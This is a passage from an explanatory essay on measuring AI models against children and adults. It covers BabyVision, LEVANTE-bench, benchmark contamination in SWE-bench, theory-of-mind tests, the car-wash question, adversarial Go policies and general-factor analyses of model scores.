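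The mental-rotation task shows why the researchers shuffled the order of the answers. In the preliminary trials, three models whose developers had trained them further for spatial reasoning all scored 59.0%, where guessing would give 50%. A model could score exactly 59.0% by favouring one answer position. Once the researchers corrected for position, no prompt reliably raised any model they tried above chance.

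Averaging the runs is fair, but counting only the best of ten would favour the machine, as the relaxed marking did for ConceptNet. Ten runs of one model are also not equivalent to ten children. Children's answers differ mainly because the children know different things, while a model's answers vary because it generates text with some randomness and the options appear in a different order.

### Putting children on one scale

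The LEVANTE software chose questions to suit each child, to spare them boredom and frustration. Two children who each got 70% right might differ greatly in ability if one had worked on fractions and the other on counting.

Item-response theory, a standard method in educational testing, deals with this by estimating an ability for each child and a difficulty for each item on the same scale. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

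P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where θ is the child's ability, δ is the item's difficulty and e is about 2.718. A child of ability 1 who meets an item of difficulty 0 has a probability of 2.718 / 3.718, or 0.73. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is exactly one half.

On a multiple-choice test, a child guessing among four pictures is right a quarter of the time, so the formula applies only to the remaining three quarters. The probability for the same child and item becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or 0.80. The table gives her chances of answering four items correctly, item by item.

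| Difficulty of the item | Without guessing | With four options |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

The last column averages 67%, which is her expected score on these four items, whether or not she has seen them all. Tan and colleagues estimated the children's accuracy on each task this way, though their scoring was slightly more elaborate. For mental rotation, it also allowed items to differ in how sharply they separate stronger children from weaker ones.

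They counted how often each model got each item right instead of giving the models a single ability score, which would have been hard to defend. Under the formula, anyone who can do an item of difficulty 3 will nearly always manage one of difficulty −1. If a model does the hard item and fails the easy one, no value of θ describes it well, much as no single mental age described the program with a large vocabulary and poor comprehension.

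### Totals, item difficulty and errors

Larger models generally scored higher. As a group, the models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and math, and badly on matrix reasoning and mental rotation. On mental rotation, all 22 models scored at about chance, including the three commercial ones (GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash). Tan and colleagues point out that special-purpose vision networks can do mental rotation very well, so this finding doesn't apply to computers in general.

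The researchers first tested whether the tasks that were hard for children were also hard for the models. Broadly they were, and the agreement was closer for larger models. To estimate the closest agreement they could expect, the researchers repeatedly split the children at random into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed. Even the commercial models agreed with the children less well than the halves agreed with each other, apparently because the models were so good at vocabulary and so bad at mental rotation. The correlation covers only six tasks, so one unusual task can change it a great deal.

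Within each task, the items that were hard for the models matched those that were hard for the children much less closely, with correlations that were mostly positive but small. Relative to each group's average in math, children did better than the models on addition and on finding a missing number, and worse on multiplication and fractions. The models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones. The models did slightly better with solid shapes, but near-chance scores leave little room for a real difference. In theory of mind, children found some kinds of question harder than others, while the models did about equally well on questions about reality, emotions and false beliefs.

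Two of the commercial models answered all the math items in this analysis correctly, so the researchers could not tell which items were harder for those models or compute a correlation for them. To compare such models with children, they would need harder items or a measure other than accuracy.

The third comparison was of errors. Suppose an item asks for the picture of a goat and offers a goat, a sheep, a spoon and a bus. Of the children, 60% choose the goat, 30% the sheep, 5% the spoon and 5% the bus. Over many runs, a model chooses the goat 60% of the time, the sheep 5%, the spoon 5% and the bus 30%. Both are 60% accurate, but most of the children's errors confuse the goat with a similar animal, and most of the model's do not.

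The researchers measured such differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each option, they multiplied the children's share by the natural logarithm of the children's share divided by the model's, then added the results. The goat and the spoon contribute nothing, because the children's and model's shares are equal for each. The sheep contributes 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.05), or 0.54, and the bus 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.30), or −0.09. The total is about 0.45 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Two identical sets of answers would have a divergence of zero.

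Tan and colleagues calculated this separately for children of different ability. On math, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models came closest to the weaker children, who were often younger, and larger models to the stronger ones. On vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model than on the children's ability. On mental rotation, the models differed little.

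The first of these patterns does not establish that models mature like children as they get bigger, because the measure rises when accuracies differ as well as when errors differ. A small model may match weaker children partly because both get many items wrong. The measure is also very sensitive to answers that a model never gives. If 5% of the children choose the bus and the model never does in its ten runs, that option alone adds about 1.2 nats under the researchers' method of handling zeros. Yet a model that chooses the bus 5% of the time in the long run has a 60% chance of not choosing it in ten runs. The researchers acknowledge that more runs would give more precise estimates. Anyone who wants to compare only the kinds of error could leave out the correct answers and compare how the wrong answers of the model and the children are distributed.

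When the researchers repeated the test in German and Spanish, the models were about as accurate as in English, though many did worse on vocabulary. The researchers warn that some models may have trained on the test items, which are publicly available.

### BabyVision

LEVANTE-bench tests several areas of thought, while *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) concentrates on visual skills. *BabyVision* contains 388 picture puzzles that need little language, collected by drawing on textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development. The solver may have to follow a line through a tangle, find the odd one out, count stacked blocks or continue a pattern. Two experts had to agree on the answer to each puzzle.

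Sixteen adults averaged 94.1% on the test. The best model, Google's Gemini3-Pro-Preview, scored 49.7%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 34.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%. The adults scored 100% at counting stacked blocks, while Gemini scored 20.5%. The researchers set each model to its highest level of reasoning effort. All the adults had at least a bachelor's degree, so 94.1% may be too high for adults in general.

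The comparison with children is much smaller. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the puzzles to 20 children at each of ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, in a single 45-minute class period. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Only Gemini consistently scored above the three-year-olds, and it was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds.

On a 20-item test, a difference of 20 percentage points is four puzzles. If we treat the 20 puzzles as a sample of all those the researchers might have used, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 11 points, before counting any uncertainty in the children's score. The gap between the model and the six-year-olds may well be real, but a different set of 20 puzzles could have made it noticeably larger or smaller. The researchers note that the children from one school may not be typical.

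Their summary also says that even three-year-olds solve the tasks "effortlessly", but the scores don't support this. If Gemini was 20 points behind the six-year-olds, it scored at most about 80%, and the three-year-olds scored lower than Gemini. Some of their mistakes may have come from the length of the test, since few three-year-olds can concentrate for 45 minutes. If so, the test understated their ability, and the comparison favoured the machines.

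Chen and colleagues suspect that the models fail because they turn pictures into something like a description and then reason about the description, which can convey "a red car on a road" but not the exact curve of a line. If so, letting a model draw its answer might reveal abilities that a written answer conceals, so they adapted 280 of the puzzles for image-generating models. The best scored only 18.3%, and none solved a maze. The experiment does not settle whether relying on descriptions caused the failures, because the image generators were different models from the ones that answered in words, and their answers were marked differently.

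To test the effect of practice, the researchers also collected 1,400 similar puzzles and used them to train a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct answer. After 18 passes through the puzzles, its BabyVision score had risen from 13.1% to 17.9%, a gain of about 19 items out of 388. It improved at completing flat patterns, from 23.3% to 45.0%, but got slightly worse overall at following lines and paths. The researchers attribute this to the training method, which they say mostly encourages longer reasoning in words and so helps little with tracing tangled lines.

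The result shows that practice on similar puzzles does not automatically produce a high score. But the model was small, and the practice puzzles were easier for it than the real ones. It scored 34.2% on the practice puzzles before training. A company with more computing power and a larger collection of harder puzzles might do much better.

### How far the scores have risen

BabyVision scores rose quickly after January. In August 2026, the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models published its own results for several models, some with a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs while it works on a puzzle.

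| Tested | Tested by | Without code interpreter | With code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Chen and colleagues | 94.1% | – |
| Gemini3-Pro-Preview | Chen and colleagues | 49.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 12.6% | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen | 28.9% | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen | 65.7% | 85.6% |

Both models with "27B" in their names have 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so size does not explain why the later one scored more than twice as high. Qwen3.8-27B is still a language model with an image-processing component attached, built on an earlier Qwen design, although Chen and colleagues had thought that progress might need a new architecture. If its scores are right, the gap in January was due more to how developers had trained their models than to a fixed limit of that kind of system. Anyone who cited BabyVision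 as proof that such models cannot see as well as a child would have had to revise the argument within eight months.

The improvement has not been general. By Qwen's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B on two tests of advanced academic knowledge but 53 points lower on BabyVision. Qwen is a rival developer, but the low score it measured is close to the 14.2% that Chen and colleagues found for the previous Claude model.

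Whether it is fair to give the model a code interpreter depends on what the comparison is for. With the interpreter, the model can run a program to enlarge part of an image or search a maze systematically, while neither the adults nor the children had a computer to help them. The 85.6% scored with the interpreter is the relevant figure if the goal is only to get the maze solved, but the 65.7% scored without it is a better guide to whether the model perceives lines and shapes as well as a person does, because the conditions were closer to equal.

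At 85.6%, the model gets about 56 of the 388 puzzles wrong, but we can't tell from either figure whether these failures are scattered across the test or concentrated in one skill, such as following lines. We also can't tell how closely Qwen's training resembled the test. The puzzles are public and anyone can make more like them, so the rise could reflect better vision, extensive practice on this type of puzzle, or contamination, meaning the test items were in the training data.

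Some versions cannot take the test because they do not accept images. Alibaba's paid service Qwen3.8-Max accepts images, but the related downloadable Qwen model accepts only text.

None of these scores corresponds to an age, because children have taken only 20 of the puzzles and no one has collected norms for the other 368.

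## Testing whether a score rests on the intended ability

The rival explanations for the Qwen model's jump on BabyVision are all consistent with the same score, so a tester has to tell them apart by looking for ways a high score can mislead.

A shortcut is a way of getting test items right without the ability the test is meant to measure. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a 2018 neural network that accurately classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training photographs. Someone photographing a mole at home without a ruler could not rely on the network's score.

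Contamination gives a model the answers in advance. According to The Yale Review, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. That is strong evidence of contamination, though a careful tester would also check whether the later problems were harder for human programmers.

Faulty test items have a wrong answer in the key or omit information needed to solve them. They usually lower scores, but they can also reward contamination. If a key wrongly lists Sydney as the capital of Australia, a pupil who has memorized the key will score higher on that question than one who correctly answers Canberra.

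### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects that AI companies widely used to compare models until early 2026. The model receives a user's bug report and the project's code from before the fix. It writes a change to the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having engineers remove bad problems from an older set.

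OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that rejected working solutions. In one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

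That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. If nobody could solve those honestly and all the others were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so a model had little room to improve except by knowing what the hidden tests required.

Some models apparently did know. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the problems, with up to 15 turns for each. All three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini recited its description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

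The audit gives examples of contamination but does not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. It covered only problems on which a strong model had struggled, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362 problems.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken too. Some of its tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the 70% or so that were sound, so they must have passed some of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, good guesses or memory. (Code that passes sound tests may still be code that a project's maintainers would reject, which is a separate problem.)

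### Altering the items

Such an audit needs access to the items and much expert labour. A test that takes less work can detect shortcuts and memorized answers. The tester changes each item so that the intended ability still leads to the right answer but the suspected shortcut leads to a wrong one. For the skin lesions, she could add rulers to photographs of benign lesions and crop rulers out of photographs of malignant ones. She also gives both versions to people to check whether the change made the items harder.

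Suppose a machine and a group of people each take 40 original items and 40 altered ones.

| | Original items | Altered items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 36 (90%) | 24 (60%) | 30 points |
| People, on average | 38 (95%) | 36 (90%) | 5 points |

The drop in people's scores suggests that the altered items are about 5 points harder. That added difficulty does not explain the other 25 points of the machine's drop.

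The subtraction assumes that extra difficulty lowers the machine's score and the people's scores by the same number of points. A weaker test-taker might lose more, and the machine started out slightly weaker. The sample is also small. If the items are a random sample of those the tester might have written, the machine's 30-point drop has a standard error of about 9 points. As a further control, the tester can make changes that leave the shortcut intact, such as renaming the characters in a story. If the machine loses 30 points on those items as well, any unfamiliar wording lowers its score, and the tester does not yet have evidence of the shortcut she suspected.

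If the shortcut gives the wrong answer to every altered item, it cannot have produced the 24 correct answers. Unless the machine could have guessed that many, it must have had another way of solving the items. This may have been the intended ability, which it used less reliably than its first score suggested.

### The false-belief dispute

Early in 2023 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models had begun to pass false-belief tests. In one of his stories, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label but cannot see inside. Kosinski gave GPT-3.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, the beginning of a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag and recorded the probability of each possible next word. The model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a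 box. The model gave a 98% probability to John looking in the basket. Kosinski compared its overall performance to that of nine-year-old children.

A model could get both answers right by following a common pattern in such stories, where people believe the label or look for an object where they last left it. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that this pattern gave the wrong answer.

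| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
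| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The model's answers were fragile in other ways. It favoured the right answer for the transparent bag when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating. Ullman had first reported that it got this version wrong too, but he traced the model's wrong answer to an extra space he had typed in the story.

Ullman argued that a few such failures should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails on 213 × 261, we shouldn't say it has learned 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it had memorized the answers. That reasoning works for a calculator, but a person might get 213 × 261 wrong without having memorized anything, so it matters how people do on the altered items.

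Ullman reported no human results, and he chose the alterations himself. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that he altered only two of Kosinski's 40 tasks. Most people would surely answer the transparent bag story correctly. The last story in the table is less clear because it includes a statement that neither man knows what happened while he was away, which a hurried reader might take to mean that Mark has forgotten the cat.

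The published version of Kosinski's study, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), was much stricter. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, an assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote all 40 tasks by hand, so that models could not have memorized them. Each task had eight stories. One involved a false belief, three closely matched controls involved a true one, and the other four were reversed versions of these. A model had to get all eight right to pass the task. Someone guessing between two answers would do this once in 256 attempts. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 passed 75%, a rate Kosinski compared with that of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

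The first version of Kosinski's study matched GPT-3.5 with nine-year-olds, but that age fell as the study developed. *Making sense of transformer success* reports the comparison as three-year-olds for GPT-3.5 and seven-year-olds for GPT-4. The children in the earlier studies had not taken these 40 tasks, so none of these ages comes from giving the models and children the same test.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* did compare models with people on the same tests, using 1,907 human participants. GPT-4 matched or exceeded the people on false beliefs but did badly at recognising a faux pas, a remark that hurts someone because the speaker does not know something. The faux pas test was the only one on which LLaMA2, a weaker model from Meta, beat the people. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory. It seems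 to have been biased towards answering that the speaker did not know, which is right whenever the story contains a real faux pas. GPT-4 apparently drew the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it, so the original test had overstated LLaMA2's ability and understated GPT-4's.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) examined the transparent-bag story by adding information to it a little at a time. It suggests that models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. This is a serious gap in common sense, but it concerns transparent containers and eyesight at least as much as other people's beliefs.

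Kosinski's controls rule out the crudest shortcut, which is always naming the false belief. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, ask researchers to also exclude learned associations between words, as people who study animals try to do. Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, along with explanations of the right answers, so a fair test of a current model needs new stories built on the same principle.

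### Arithmetic with an irrelevant clause

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the same method to GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned the problems into templates and changed the names and numbers, which should hardly affect the score of a model that can solve this kind of problem. In a harder version, they added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one example, quoted in The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The kiwis' size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185.

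All the models did worse with the added clause, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%. The wrong answers suggest that the models had learned to use every number given, a shortcut that works on most textbook problems because nearly every number in them is needed. Many schoolchildren learn the same shortcut. The Apple study did not test people on the altered problems, so its results show that the models were unreliable but not how much worse they were than ten-year-olds.

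Those results are now dated. AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so they could probably handle the arithmetic. The medals don't show whether they have stopped using irrelevant facts. Some of the best recent evidence on that comes from a joke about a car.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, people on social media began sharing chatbots' answers to a simple question: if you want to wash your car and the nearest car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich tested 53 models through Opper, a company that sells access to them. In a single trial, 42 wrongly recommended walking. When he asked each model ten times, only five recommended driving every time, and 33 never did. The reasons given for walking were that the distance is short and that walking saves fuel.

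A model could give the right answer for reasons unrelated to the car. On the first trial, two models from the company Perplexity recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. In all ten later runs, one of them gave the same argument but recommended walking.

IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports the objection that the question leaves out too much. People rarely ask whether to walk or drive unless both are possible, so a listener might suppose that the car is already there. Only 71.5% of the 10,000 people who answered the same question for Wunderlich chose driving, which supports the objection somewhat. But the models' stated reasons mostly concern distance and fuel, not where the car might be. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic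 wash, but still recommended walking.

A question with one right answer also can't distinguish a model that takes the car into account from one that always recommends driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, dealt with both problems. They first tested seven models whose exact probabilities anyone can inspect, varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that properly accounted for the need to bring the car would prefer driving to the car wash at any distance. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and that need only made walking somewhat less likely throughout. Six of the models favoured walking at short range and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

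The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but it only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. It had chosen driving only once in Wunderlich's ten runs, which used slightly different wording and a slightly different answer format.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions. In one version, an unstated requirement rules out the easy option, and in the other, a small edit removes that requirement. Someone going to the car wash to wash their car has to drive, but someone going there to buy a gift card can walk. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the answer to each version, which removes most of the ambiguity. The table shows how often the people and some of the ten models chose the more demanding option, such as driving.

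| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 9.8% | 87 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |

A model that always chose the demanding option would score 100% in the first column and have a difference of zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in the first column but came fourth of the ten models on the difference, because it often applied requirements that were no longer there. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the people. The people's figures somewhat overstate their performance, because the same judgments were used to choose which pairs to keep.

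The models still did worst on questions like the car-wash one, where some object has to be at the destination. They chose correctly 73% of the time on these and at least 92% of the time on every other type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time. An IBM scientist had said that models would no longer get the original question wrong because they had learned it from the internet. That seems premature, since 36 of 49 models still chose walking in a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*.

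The experiment also has some bearing on Oliver's kiwis, because adding an irrelevant clause, such as the colour of a couch, hardly changed the models' answers. Irrelevant numbers may mislead models more. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, that were full of numbers inviting a calculation. The more numbers a request contained, the less often the models refused it. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the mistake only 54.8% of the time. The researchers had picked requests that a strong model failed, so the results don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. Every request was also impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored very well.

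Attempts to fix the fault have the same problem. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car-wash question from 0% to 85% by making it set out the situation and the task before answering. Li and colleagues tried three prompts with a similar purpose on four models and scored both halves of each pair. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved the score, by about four points. Jo's prompt might do better, but we cannot tell from the car-wash question alone whether it made the model think about the car or just made it more likely to recommend driving.

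### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs

The altered items discussed so far exposed weaknesses in models that were good but not outstanding. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human champion. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though amateurs could beat it. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones. People could learn the tactic too. The Financial Times reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, won 14 of 15 games with it.

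KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. The 2024 follow-up study *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* tested that fix and two others: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Some fixes stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with new versions of the ring.

The contest was not quite fair to KataGo, because its opponent could play an enormous number of practice games against a program that never changed. Nobody can search a human champion for weaknesses that way, but a champion who had lost to the ring once would look out for it in the next game. KataGo earned its results against ordinary opponents without leaked answers or faulty scoring, yet those results did not reveal that it couldn't recognise a threat that an amateur can see.

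A small experiment in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how such a gap can arise. Bhatia trained a language model on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The model solved 99.9% of new, randomly scrambled boards. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it could not have memorized them all. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made several wrong moves and then tried an illegal one.

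Random scrambling rarely produces easy boards: only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so Bhatia's 3,000 test boards had roughly a 0.1% chance of including one. A larger random test would have made the score more precise without revealing the problem. He found the problem by choosing a board that anyone who understood the puzzle could solve, but that his training method would almost never have produced.

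### When people take shortcuts too

As defenders of AI point out, people also rely on shortcuts and fail altered items. More than a quarter of Wunderlich's 10,000 respondents said the user should walk to the car wash, but nobody concludes that they don't know what a car wash is. One failure doesn't disprove an ability, because most people sometimes fail at things they can do.

A pattern of wrong answers can help distinguish a shortcut from ordinary lapses, which a single wrong answer can't do. Lapses are scattered across original and altered items, and the same person often gets the item right on a second try. A shortcut produces errors mainly on items where it conflicts with the right answer, and the wrong answers match those the shortcut would give. These errors should also become more common as the misleading cue gets stronger. The tester should write these predictions down before running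 the test, because almost any set of errors can be made to fit some shortcut afterwards.

Many of the car-wash failures fit the second description. Thirty-three models were wrong all ten times, for the same reasons. In a separate set of questions, Li and colleagues varied the strength of the misleading cue, and accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one. GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten, is harder to classify. It mentioned fuel efficiency in its wrong answers, so it was probably following the same cue but sometimes overriding it.

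A model that relies on a shortcut may also have the intended ability. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without giving any examples. The rules were so unusual that following common word patterns would often produce the wrong answer. The models' translations still tended to shift in the direction the rules required, and some matched the answer key exactly, although familiar patterns continued to influence them. These results are early and most of the models found the tasks hard, but imitation of common word patterns does not explain the successes.

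Wu and colleagues found something similar by removing the surrounding task. When a model had noticed that a request was impossible but complied anyway, they asked it again about the impossibility alone, and it could often supply the relevant fact. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to use it. The same is presumably true of the people who chose walking, but a person who walks to the car wash will notice by the time he arrives that he has left the car at home, while a chatbot that advised walking gets no such reminder unless the user reports the mistake.

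## Judging breadth from success on some tasks

Even if a tester has ruled out shortcuts and leaked answers, and a model really can do arithmetic, its other abilities still need testing. Someone who hires a bookkeeper because she did well on an arithmetic test also expects her to understand a letter from the tax office and to notice when an invoice looks odd. A century of measurements supports that expectation for people, but researchers have had to start measuring again to learn whether a model's success on one task predicts success on others.

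### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Psychologists express this tendency as a correlation, which is 0 when knowing one score doesn't help to predict the other and 1 when the two rise together perfectly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between a wide range of human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. If the correlation between vocabulary and puzzle-solving is 0.5, and a woman has a larger vocabulary than 84% of people, the best guess is that she solves puzzles better than about 69% of them. Such a prediction is useful, but many people are good at one task and poor at another.

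Factor analysis summarises many such correlations on the assumption that one hidden quantity, called a factor, contributes to every score. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If only the factor connects two tests, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. So if five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, they fit a single factor with loadings of about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. The square of a loading is the share of the variance in that test's scores that the factor accounts for, which here is half. In real human data, the general factor, or *g*, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores.

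The calculation does not show what *g* is. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity, which is well established, from *g* as a single mental capacity that causes the regularity, which is disputed. Spearman thought of this capacity as a kind of mental energy, and later writers have suggested processing speed. But Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests would correlate even without such a capacity, if each drew on many small processes and shared some of them with other tests. Another theory is that abilities help one another grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier.

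An employer can use the correlations without knowing which theory is right if the applicant belongs to the population in which psychologists measured them. Language models are outside that population and may lack whatever causes the correlations in people.

### The general factor in models

Researchers look for a general factor in machines by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near copies, so the researchers cut the sample to 591. They compared these models on 12 tests of common sense, reading, knowledge and mathematics. Every pair of tests correlated positively, the average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. By these figures, abilities correlate more strongly in language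 models than in people.

The choice of tests explains part of the difference. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test. By comparison, the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. The models' tests were also very long, which removes much of the random error that weakens correlations between people's scores. On the six shortest tests, the models' average correlation was 0.63.

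Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence. They take intelligence to involve solving new problems, but a model could also do well on all 12 tests by having learned a great deal about many subjects.

A separate collection of results gave almost the same average. *Benchmark correlations*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings. Rankings from benchmarks on different subjects correlated nearly as strongly as those from benchmarks on the same subject.

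Because of this agreement, Epoch combines dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's general capability into an expected score. Harder benchmarks have curves further along the capability scale, and some curves are steeper than others. Epoch estimates all the curves and all the models' capabilities together, much as item-response theory does with test questions and test-takers. A model needs results on only four benchmarks to get an index value, so the index can compare models with no benchmarks in common.

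Epoch AI's scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience. It describes the scale as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as they do for IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The estimates are also less precise than a ranking suggests. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 161.3, with an uncertainty range of 158.4 to 170.3. Claude Fable 5, from June, scores 161.0 with nearly the same range, so these scores don't show which model is more capable.

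### How much of the factor is the calendar

Shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a group of children aged four to ten, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Among children of the same age, the correlation would nearly vanish. Newer AI models likewise tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, which alone would produce a general factor. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will correlate more highly for this reason.

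In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tried to remove the effect of release date on benchmark scores. The data came from the July 2026 public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, which runs every model on the same tests. They covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, meaning models at particular settings of reasoning effort, but only 96 configurations had results on all 12 benchmarks. Among these, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date could predict, the factor's share fell to 59.6%.

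The drop of 14.9 percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7. Before the analysis, Zhu had set 15 points as the threshold for a substantial effect, and so reported a narrow miss. Counting each model once, instead of once per setting, produced a drop of 24.1 points. Release date probably explains a good part of the general factor, but a large factor seems to remain among models of the same age. (The 74.5% isn't comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 65.6%, because it leaves out whatever is peculiar to each benchmark.)

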